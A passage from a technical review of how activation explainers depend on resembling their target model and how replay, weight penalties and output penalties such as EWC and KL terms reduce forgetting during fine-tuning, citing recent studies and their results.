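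The experiment is weak evidence that forgetting isn't the main problem. Steering vectors have much less capacity to overwrite knowledge than LoRA does, yet the oracle that used them was worse at the harder task. But a small number of parameters can change a model's behavior a lot, and the post doesn't report either oracle's general abilities.

In a control experiment without activations, the steering-vector oracle fell to chance on yes-or-no questions about the invented people, but the LoRA oracle still got 60% right. Karvonen and colleagues had reported 69% with activations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researcher suspects that a bug makes some of the original questions vary between runs. Still, much of the LoRA oracle's advantage over chance may come from the questions. Someone who has never heard of Maria Silva could guess that she is more likely to love pizza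 than some obscure dish.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) ran a similar control on a different kind of explainer. LoRA fine-tuning made the model much better at classification-style questions, such as those about sentiment, even without an activation. The model still needed the activation to recover facts or summarize the text well.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that general ability can raise an explainer's score without making it more faithful. Bauer and colleagues suggest comparing an oracle with a copy of the model that is trained on the same questions but reads the preceding text instead of the activations. Beating that copy would be a demanding test, because the copy could recreate the activations internally.

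### Does a model explain itself better than a stronger model does?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. The explainers learned to say what kinds of text each feature found by a sparse autoencoder responds to. The researchers then tested them on new features and on whole activations, which they had not been trained on.

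For the new features, a language model compared each description with a reference label. For whole activations, another model used the description to predict how strongly the vector would match the target's activations at each word of a text. The score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and real values.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
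| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | Identical at the start | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained converter | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, best of five attempts | Identical | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The similarity column compares the models' activations on the same text. The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the target but was much worse at explaining whole activations. Even the copy without fine-tuning did better at this, although it had an advantage because the researchers counted only the best of its five attempts.

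The differences were much smaller on new features, which resembled the training data. This suggests that an unrelated model can learn to describe the kind of vector it is trained on, but a copy of the target describes unfamiliar vectors better. Describing unfamiliar vectors would matter more to auditors. The copy also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own lower final score.

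The team saw the same advantage when models had to predict how the target's answers would change. In one task, the researchers removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and each model predicted the effect on its own answers better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B was correct about its own answers 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B was correct about Qwen's 58.1% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama was correct 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%.

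This advantage doesn't always come from reading activations. In another task, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with ones from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict the target's resulting answer. Qwen got 64.0% right about itself, and Llama got 54.1% right about Qwen. When the researchers trained Qwen without giving it the inserted activations, it still got 59.9% right. A copy of the target processes the prompt much as the target does, which probably helps it predict the target's answers.

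### Is resemblance only a matter of format?

The similarity figures in the table are hard to interpret because two models can represent the same information along different directions. Their activations would then have almost no measured similarity, even though a suitable conversion could make one model's activations readable to the other.

The 70-billion-parameter model's activations are longer than the target's, so Li, Guo and colleagues used a linear converter between them. When the converter started with random weights, the model scored 12.6 on whole activations. Training the converter beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the score to 33.8. The random converter could change only through low-rank updates, which may have been too restrictive. Some of the larger model's disadvantage evidently came from the difference in activation format, and a better converter might reduce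 it further.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* used a more elaborate converter, which turns an activation into a series of vectors that the explainer can process like words. The converter first learns to recover the target's input text while the explainer's weights stay frozen. The two then train together on about 950,000 questions and answers. The study scored answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference answer.

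With this converter, Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, while Llama scored 0.379 on its own. For activations from Gemma-3-4B, there was no reliable difference between Qwen and Gemma as explainers. The advantage of self-explanation was most consistent for specific facts, where Llama scored 0.421 and Qwen 0.402.

The study also took a LoRA addition trained on Llama's activations and reused it to explain Qwen's, training only a new converter. This worked about as well as training everything on Qwen's activations, with scores of 0.347 and 0.344. The skill of answering questions about activations therefore seems partly separable from knowledge of a particular target model.

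These results don't contradict those of Li, Guo and colleagues. The questions here came from the same collections of text as the training data, and unrelated models did best on such questions in the earlier study. It is unclear whether an unrelated explainer with a good converter would do as well on other activations, such as those of a model hiding a secret.

### Do larger explainers do better?

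In earlier work, explainers read texts that activated a neuron, a single unit of the network, instead of receiving activations as vectors. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) found that more capable explainers gave better explanations, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fine-tuned explainer with 8 billion parameters whose descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Specialized training can therefore make up for much of the general ability a model lacks when the task is narrow.

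*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compared explainers of different sizes from the Gemma 3 family, all trained on 12,000 examples. For features from early layers, accuracy on one measure was 19.6% with 1 billion parameters, 32.9% with 4 billion and 48.1% for a larger model. With twice the training data, the smallest model's accuracy fell slightly, to 17.6%.

But the explainers appear to have described features of their own activations. If so, the models being explained grew along with the explainers. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. For the smallest model, it fell from 19.6% at layer 7 to 3.9% at layer 22. The paper suggests that inserting a vector late leaves the model fewer layers to process it. So an explainer may need enough computation after the insertion, as well as knowledge and language skills.

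*Universal Activation Verbalizer* offers a better-controlled comparison, because Qwen models of different sizes all explained the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, validation loss is the error on questions held out from the training set, so lower is better.

| Explainer | Validation loss | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.368 |
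| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.388 |

An explainer evidently doesn't have to be as large as its target. Most of the improvement in BERTScore came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In another comparison, Qwen3-4B had a validation loss of 1.659 on Gemma-3-12B's activations, close to the 1.600 that Gemma-3-12B had on its own.

Better scores on these measures don't necessarily mean fewer confabulations. In one case, the source text reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, and the explainer answered that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. This kind of answer can earn partial credit because it shares words and a subject with the reference. When language models judged a sample of answers about specific facts, 64% to 70% were at least partly right about the topic but only 24% to 30% about the details. The study didn't repeat this check for explainers of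 different sizes, and Anthropic's released NLAs can't show whether larger explainers confabulate less because they differ in more than size.

### Two ways for fine-tuning to do harm

If explainers need both resemblance to the target and general ability, fine-tuning could damage either. It could change the model so much that its layers no longer process the target's activations properly, or weaken the knowledge and language skills needed to describe those activations.

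An explainer doesn't seem to get worse merely by becoming less like its target. A fine-tuned copy of the target explains the target's activations better than an untouched copy does, even though it is less like the target, because it has been trained to read them. Small changes to the target also seem tolerable. When *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned targets, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

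The best evidence that general ability matters comes from an experiment in which Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned explainers for Gemma-2-9B. A copy of Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5% on describing new features. The instruction-tuned version scored 57.1%, even though its activations presumably differ a little from the target's. The team credits the abilities it gained from instruction tuning. If they are right, an explainer that lost those abilities would probably get worse.

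However, instruction tuning barely changed Llama's score on new features and slightly lowered its score on whole activations. The reference labels were also noisy. When the team examined 100 of the Llama explainer's descriptions that had scored zero, they found clear mistakes by the explainer in only about 27, and more often found problems with the labels.

If general forgetting seriously harmed explanations, we might also expect LoRA to produce better explainers than retraining all the weights, since LoRA usually changes a model less. Li, Guo and colleagues found almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 76.0 and 76.2 on new features and 50.6 and 49.7 on whole activations. But they didn't measure how much either version had forgotten.

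Explainers can forget explaining skills they learned earlier. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first trained an explainer to classify and summarize texts from their activations, then trained it only on specific facts. Its BERTScore for facts rose from 0.143 to 0.366, while its score for the earlier tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided nearly all of this loss. Forgetting made explanations worse here, but the model forgot skills from its explainer training, not abilities of the original model.

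### Has anyone measured both at once?

The direct test would be to measure an explainer's general abilities and the faithfulness of its explanations at the same points in training. No published study of activation explainers appears to have done this. A study of models that explain their own behavior from text alone offers some indirect evidence.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer, then ran both prompts to check. Always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time for a model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the details of each example:

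$$\text{skill} = \text{score}_{\text{model}} - \text{score}_{\text{simple rule}}$$

Training three models on these questions with reinforcement learning and LoRA improved self-modeling skill in all three. Training on one type of question sometimes improved answers to other types. But the models never read activations, so the results may not apply to oracles or NLAs.

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did in some tests, and they conclude that an explainer's general capability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. But they also found that some smaller models were better than several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change their own answers.

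The training method mattered too. Models given supervised training on the same data performed far worse when the type of question changed, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this. NLA verbalizers also get supervised training first and reinforcement learning second, but nobody has tested whether they too lose the ability to answer other kinds of question.

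## How does replay protect old abilities?

Replay mixes examples of a model's earlier tasks into its new training data, so that training corrects damage to old abilities as it appears. These examples can be text that the model wrote before fine-tuning. In most tests, replay prevents most of the forgetting. It seems to protect general habits, such as how to answer a question, better than it protects large numbers of separate facts.

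### A loss with two terms

Training with replay minimizes the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

The first term is the error on the new examples, the second is the error on the replayed old examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. In the earlier model with two weights, the second term pushes the second weight down, so training ends at (3, −1) instead of (3, 1).

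Many teams never set $\lambda$ and simply shuffle old examples into the new data. If replay makes up a share $p$ of the mix, this is equivalent to choosing $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. The number of replay examples needed for $N$ new ones is

$$R = \frac{p}{1-p}\,N$$

To make replay 5% of a training mix that also contains an activation oracle's million examples, we need about 52,600 replayed examples (0.05/0.95 × 1,000,000). A 10% share takes about 111,000, and a 50% share takes a million. If the loss averages over tokens, 5% of the examples can have much more than 5% of the influence on training, because an oracle's answer is often a single word while a replayed answer may run to hundreds.

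### Original data, stand-ins and the model's own text

Old examples can come from the model's original training data, but most developers keep that data private. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Nemotron model further on legal or German text while replaying its original training data. They then did the same with Qwen3.5 models, but replayed Nemotron's data because Qwen's is not public. This substitute still helped. With their method of choosing replay examples, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on general tests fell 60% less after legal training than they did without replay, and 43% less after German training. On these tests, their method's advantage over ordinary replay was smaller than it was with the original data, probably because Nemotron's data matched Qwen's abilities less well.

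A language model can also write its own replay data. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 method called Deep Generative Replay, in which generated examples replace earlier data that is no longer available. A later method, LAMOL, used one language model both to do the tasks and to generate the replay examples.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used a very simple form of replay. They froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sampled text from it and used that text as the old data. They first taught a tiny model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. The model lost each task as it learned the next under ordinary training, but kept all four when trained with self-generated replay.

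Next they trained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting, whether the old text was real or generated. With LoRA and no replay, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, so training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

In their most realistic test, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. To get old text from this chat model, they gave it only the token that marks the start of a document. It produced text resembling web pages, such as the opening of a medical article or an essay on Cinderella. They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Replay prevented almost all of the forgetting, but only with the right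 loss function.

### Matching probabilities instead of words

Marek and colleagues compared two versions of the old-data term. One is ordinary next-token training on the replayed text. The other penalizes the KL divergence between the old model's next-token probabilities and the new model's. On the Verilog task, the KL penalty worked equally well with Llama's own text and with stand-in text from another model's training data. Next-token training on the stand-in text made Llama forget more than it did with no replay.

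The two losses push the model's score for each possible next token in these directions:

$$\text{next-word: } \mathbf{1}[y = w] - p_\theta(y) \qquad\qquad \text{matching: } p_0(y) - p_\theta(y)$$

Here $w$ is the word in the replayed text, $\mathbf{1}[y = w]$ is 1 for that word and 0 for all others, $p_0$ is the old model's probability and $p_\theta$ is the current model's. Suppose that after "Maria phoned her brother and asked him for a", the old model gives "ride" 70%, "lift" 20% and "loan" 10%, and fine-tuning hasn't changed these probabilities. Matching then pushes no word up or down, because the two models already agree. If the next word in the replayed text is "loan", next-word training pushes "loan" up by 0.9, "ride" down by 0.7 and "lift" down by 0.2.

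Over many samples of the old model's own text, these pushes cancel, so the two losses have the same average effect on the model, and next-word training is only noisier. The pushes don't cancel on someone else's text. If its writers use "lift" half the time, the average push on "lift" is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the model starts learning their habits as well as the new task.

The choice of training loss may matter less than the choice of replay text. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts from two technical fields and compared several kinds of replay. The table gives the average drop in points on five general tests.

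| Replayed text | What the model learns to match | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| The model's own text, generated without a prompt | Probabilities | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Words | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | Words | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | Probabilities | 2.4 |

With the model's own answers, matching probabilities worked only slightly better than matching words. Who wrote the answers made a bigger difference, and so did whether the model was prompted when it wrote them. Without a prompt, the model writes text that looks like web pages, whereas users and most tests give it instructions.

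Shi and colleagues also found that without replay, the models' typical answer on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20, like the short answers in the new data. Scores on tests that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average, but scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed. Marek and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests for Llama, so their near-perfect result may not extend to following instructions. Oracles and verbalizers also train on short answers, so their developers should use both kinds of test.

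### Room for new knowledge

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for both its old abilities and the new ones. Marek and colleagues trained two English models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then taught both Spanish with replay. The model trained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was close to the limit of what it could store, so its English got worse with every improvement in Spanish. Among models that were equally good before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less, though replay made more difference than size.

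A low learning rate in fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, the models could learn at a high rate without much forgetting. A high learning rate in the original training reduced forgetting too. Apart from the Verilog test and the 205-million-parameter model, these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so the size of each effect may differ in the 7- to 70-billion-parameter models that people use as explainers. Capacity could still be a concern for the smaller explainers, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

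### Does the replayed text have to contain the old skill?

In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had chat models write whole dialogues before fine-tuning. For newer models, the prompt was only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a plausible question, then answered it. The team mixed 10,000 of these dialogues with 10,000 examples of five tasks, including translation and summarization, and trained five models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

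This gives 50 comparisons across five general tests. The models trained with dialogues never did worse than those trained on the tasks alone, and they scored highest of all the methods in 40 comparisons. Recovery was sometimes far from complete. Llama-2-7B's score for following instructions fell from 44.6% to 0.7% after full fine-tuning on the tasks, and the dialogues brought it back only to 25.1%.

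Replaying the model's own dialogues worked better than replaying other text, even text that seemed better suited to the test. Llama-3-8B scored 75.8% on school mathematics before training and 65.6% after LoRA training on the tasks alone. With its own dialogues added, it scored 74.2%, and with dialogues from the much stronger Llama-3-70B, it scored 72.8%. With dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 62.4%, which was worse than with no replay. When the mathematics test's training questions were added, the score dropped sharply, then recovered slowly and only partly.

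Only about 5% of Llama's dialogues involved mathematics, logic or code. When the team removed all of them, its mathematics score was still 73.7%, so the dialogues can't have worked mainly by giving it practice at mathematics. Sun and colleagues argue that unfamiliar style causes much of the forgetting, because training on it makes large changes to the weights that have little to do with the text's content, and that familiar text counteracts these changes. This agrees with the evidence on spurious forgetting, where the model keeps an ability but stops using it. Keeping the model writing full answers may also be enough, since a model that stops writing out its steps will do worse at mathematics.

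### Old facts need more coverage

Particular facts seem to need more than familiar style. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model with one layer, which stores facts as associations between words and answers. After enough training, the associations match the frequencies in the training data, wherever they started. If the new data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mix, the answers associated with a word $s$ settle at

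$$\Pr(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\Pr_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) + \alpha\,\Pr_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

Suppose every Maria in the old data studied law and every Maria in the new data studied physics. Without replay, the model ends up associating the name only with physics. With 10% replay, law keeps a 10% share of the association. That can be enough to preserve an old fact, because the simplified model adds the logarithms of frequencies across all parts of a name. A frequency of zero rules an answer out, but a low frequency only lowers its score, and the surname can outweigh that.

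In this theory, penalties on changing the weights slow forgetting but barely change the model's final state, whereas replay does change it. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as linear attention, but the researchers found the same pattern in a real 160-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies. Even when replayed biographies made up only 10% of the new training mix, the model kept a substantial part of its old knowledge. Replaying one biography of every person also protected more of that knowledge than replaying two biographies each for half the people.

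Generated replay did much worse on these facts. Even when examples generated with LAMOL's method made up half of the mix, the model got the first token of old answers right only 21% of the time. The paper's own method, STOC, takes the phrases in the new text that get the most attention from the model and has the old model continue them. This produces text about the names and words that the new data is most likely to overwrite. STOC raised accuracy to 56%, or 59% with some layers frozen, still well below the roughly 95% the model scored before the new training.

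If a model knows five facts about each of 100,000 people, a modest number of random samples from it can't cover them all. Explainers depend on the same kind of knowledge, so replay that preserves an explainer's ability to follow instructions might still let it forget many facts.

### When to replay

Most replay schedules are fixed in advance, but forgetting isn't steady. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, measured it as a model learned a series of tasks and found that it was about seven times as fast in the first 60 steps of a task as in steps 240 to 300. They therefore replay often at first and then at growing intervals, and they measure time by how far the weights have moved:

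$$\tau_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert \Theta_i - \Theta_{i-1} \rVert$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is the list of trainable weights after step $i$. The distance the weights move in the first 24 steps counts as one "day", and replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, a pattern borrowed from research on human memory. If the weights move 3 units in the first 24 steps, the fourth replay comes once they have moved 21 units, however many steps that takes. In practice it came between steps 140 and 180, depending on the task.

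The method stores 2% of each earlier task's examples. On one 15-task sequence it scored 42.5, compared with 41.3 when the team counted steps instead of movement and 37.2 when they reversed the order of the intervals. So replaying early mattered more than how they measured time. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting much better than changes in its weights, so measuring time by changes in outputs might work better.

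*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) also replays stored examples at growing intervals, but measures those intervals in ordinary training steps. It estimates a memory strength for each example, which fades faster when the model's error on that example is high, and replays the examples with the lowest strength more often. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on three tests with this method, 52.8% with replay at fixed intervals and 52.1% without replay.

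Thede and colleagues measure forgetting directly. They score each old example by how much the model's error on it has risen since the start:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x)$$

New examples get a similar score for how much the model still has to learn from them, and the highest-scoring examples of either kind fill the next batch. At the start, all the old examples score zero, so the model trains almost entirely on new ones. As the model forgets, more old examples enter the batches, mostly from the subjects it has forgotten most. When Nemotron was trained on German, this method produced a replay share of 24%, which was not set in advance. After training on legal text, the model lost 4.9 points on general tests with this method, compared with 6.7 with a fixed 10% replay share. It learned the legal text equally well in both cases.

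### Replay in a 120-billion-parameter model

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes replay in a model meant for practical use. Locai Labs fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to use a computer terminal, understand Welsh and know British customs. About 22% of the training examples were replay: 15,000 from Nemotron's original data and about 10,000 that Nemotron had generated, some with written reasoning and some without. Replay made up only about 10% of the text because the terminal examples were very long.

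The model's score on a small Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%. Its scores on school mathematics and following instructions stayed level or rose slightly. But Locai did not train a 120-billion-parameter version without replay, and it also used LoRA and a low learning rate, so it is unclear how much replay contributed to these results.

A pilot on a 4-billion-parameter model included a version without replay. In that version, the model's score for following instructions fell from 88.7% to 86.1%. With generated replay, it was 88.2%. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The replayed prompts were for chat and instructions, which may be why they didn't help with mathematics. The team also changed other settings between runs, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

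### Adding a new kind of input

Teaching a text model to understand speech is more like training an explainer, because the model has to learn to read something other than text. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) added 10,000 speech tokens to the vocabulary of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it to transcribe speech, then to speak, then to answer spoken questions.

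The study compared three ways to protect old abilities. Replay added a few examples from each earlier stage to the training data, plus text dialogues written by a related Llama model. Merging averaged the final weights with those from earlier stages. The third method scaled down the LoRA addition after training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best of three merging methods for general questions.

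| Protection | General questions in text | Trivia in text | Following instructions | General questions in speech, answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 78.9 | 67.1 | – |
| None | 14.3 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Merging | 19.3 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| LoRA scaled down by a sixteenth | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 50.3 |

Replay had this effect even though each earlier dataset contributed only five examples for every thousand new ones. The comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage because the team tested only weak versions of them. The merged model gave 90% of the weight to the final stage, and the strongest scaling reduced the LoRA addition by only an eighth. The team had also fully retrained several other parts of the model, and scaling the LoRA addition didn't undo those changes.

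The last column matters most for explainers. Replay raised the score on the new task from 7% to 50%, presumably because answering a spoken question requires knowing the answer as well as understanding the speech. If explaining an activation also draws on old knowledge, replay could improve explanations as well as preserve other abilities. However, training an explainer may do less damage to begin with, because activations are less foreign to it than speech is to a text model.

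### What replay costs

Replay takes extra computing if the old examples are added on top of the new data. A 5% share adds about 5% more examples, and one old example for each new one doubles the number. Matching probabilities also requires running the old model on the replayed text or storing its outputs. Replay batches can be smaller than the new-data batches, and Marek and colleagues usually made them a quarter of the size. With their more complex schedules, *MSSR* took 5% longer than replay at fixed intervals, and *FOREVER* took about 23% longer than simple mixing on an 8-billion-parameter model. Thede and colleagues have to train a separate specialist on the new data, then score two candidates for every example they train on.

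Replay also requires choosing what to replay and how much. It directly protects the model only on the kinds of prompt it includes, and nobody can list every ability worth keeping. The right amount depends on how harsh the new training is. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) used replay for 6.25% of each batch, which prevented a loss of reasoning ability during gentle further training but only reduced it in stress tests.

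Replay can slow learning of the new task, but the studies disagree about how much. Thede and colleagues found that larger fixed shares of replay left the model worse at the new subject. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) used generated replay for 59 of 256 training examples, and the model forgot less but also improved less on the new task. But Shi and colleagues found that models learned new facts as well with replay as without it. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replay over five training stages raised the average score by 3.8 points and did not change performance on the newest skill.

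Much of the disagreement probably arises because Shi and colleagues added replay to a full set of new examples, whereas Thede and colleagues kept the total fixed, so each old example displaced a new one. Adding too much replay can still hurt performance on the new tasks, which dropped sharply when Sun and colleagues used more than 1.25 dialogues per task example.

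## How do penalties and limits on change protect old abilities?

A developer with no old examples to replay can instead keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. They can penalize changes to the weights or outputs during training, or limit the updates directly. These methods usually reduce forgetting, but most of them also make the model learn less of the new task. In several recent tests, a well-chosen learning rate worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

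### Penalties on changing the weights

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It works like a spring on each weight that pulls it back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffer on weights that matter more to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old data}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

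Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$, known as the weight's Fisher information, is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the old answers.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, with importances of 9 and 1, and the new task needs them to add up to 4. Ordinary training raises both to 2, which makes the sum in the penalty 9 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 10. Raising the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 1.8 also solves the task, but the sum is 9 × 0.2² + 1 × 1.8² = 3.6. EWC therefore moves the second weight nine times as far as the first. The penalty also makes the total fall short of 4. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the new-task loss is half the squared error, the weights add up to about 3.05 when training ends. A smaller $\lambda$ would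 bring them closer to 4 but protect the old task less.

EWC assumes that a solution to the new task exists near the old weights, which is plausible for a large network because many settings of its weights work equally well. It also treats each weight separately, which fails for the earlier model whose old task was to add its two weights. Both weights have an importance of 1, so with $\lambda$ = 1 EWC ends at (2, 1). The model outputs 2 instead of 3 on the new task and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. Replay lowers the second weight to preserve the old answer, but EWC penalizes that change.

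Kirkpatrick's team tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the next one properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and made learning slightly less efficient.

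Importance is much harder to estimate for a language model. Fully accounting for how weights can offset each other requires an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Even EWC's simplified version requires an importance and an old value for every weight.

A more basic problem is that the calculation requires old data (*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, 2025), and developers of language models seldom release their training data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, as a substitute. A weight that matters for following instructions but not for MMLU would then look unimportant, and EWC would leave it unprotected.

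The scale of the estimates also matters. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* adjusted them using the first task's average, because another common adjustment would have changed the penalty's strength by several orders of magnitude. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) computes the estimates with less compute by reusing squared gradients the optimizer already tracks, but it tested EWC only on networks with about 2 million weights or fewer.

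*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) makes the problem smaller by applying an importance-weighted penalty only to the weights that LoRA trains. This reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points. Estimating importance from a broader set of stand-in data worked better, and a stronger penalty made the model learn less, or learn more slowly. EWC can also leave less room for new learning over a long series of tasks. *NORACL* (2026) shows that a simplified network of fixed size can store a smaller share of each new task as tasks accumulate. This matters less for explainers, which usually go through only one or two stages of training.

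### Penalties on changing the outputs

Many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the answers, so it may be better to protect the answers directly. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did this for image classifiers. They ran the old network on the new task's pictures and recorded the probability it gave to each of its old labels. Then they added outputs for the new labels and trained the network on

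$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \lambda \sum_i y_i \log \hat{y}_i$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old label $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the current one. They also adjusted both sets of probabilities so that small values counted for more. The method needs no old pictures, but it assumes that keeping the old outputs on new pictures will also keep them on old pictures.

Learning without forgetting works better when the new pictures resemble the old ones. When a network that recognized places learned to identify birds, its score on places fell by 8.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 3.8 with learning without forgetting. It fell by 1.5 with joint training on old and new pictures, a form of replay. The method did worst when a network trained on photographs of objects learned handwritten digits. Its score on the photographs was only 2.8 points higher than with ordinary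 fine-tuning, and 7.2 points lower than with joint training. Pictures of digits give little information about how a network tells dog breeds apart. The method interfered little with new learning, though, and on most of the new tasks it did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

The choice of inputs matters. Suppose we take the model that adds two weights and penalize changes in its output on the new task's input, (1, 0), as heavily as errors on the new task. Training ends with weights (2, 1), the same poor compromise as with EWC. If we instead penalize changes in its output on the old task's input, (1, 1), training ends with weights (3, −1), which solve both tasks.

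The choice of prompts matters even more for language models. Li and Hoiem's network had separate outputs for old and new labels, but a language model uses one vocabulary for everything, so penalizing changes to its outputs on the new task's prompts directly opposes what it is meant to learn. A penalty on other prompts need not, which helps explain why replay with output matching can protect so much with little interference with the new task. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) avoids choosing prompts by replaying text that the original model generates without a prompt.

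### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty on the new task's own prompts. For a prompt $x$, the model $\pi$ is trained to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

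$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and one earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the better answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta$ = 0.02, about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty for making an answer likely is largest when the reference model would rarely give that answer. If the better answer starts out a million times less likely than the other, it needs a reward advantage of 13.8$\beta$ just to become equally likely.

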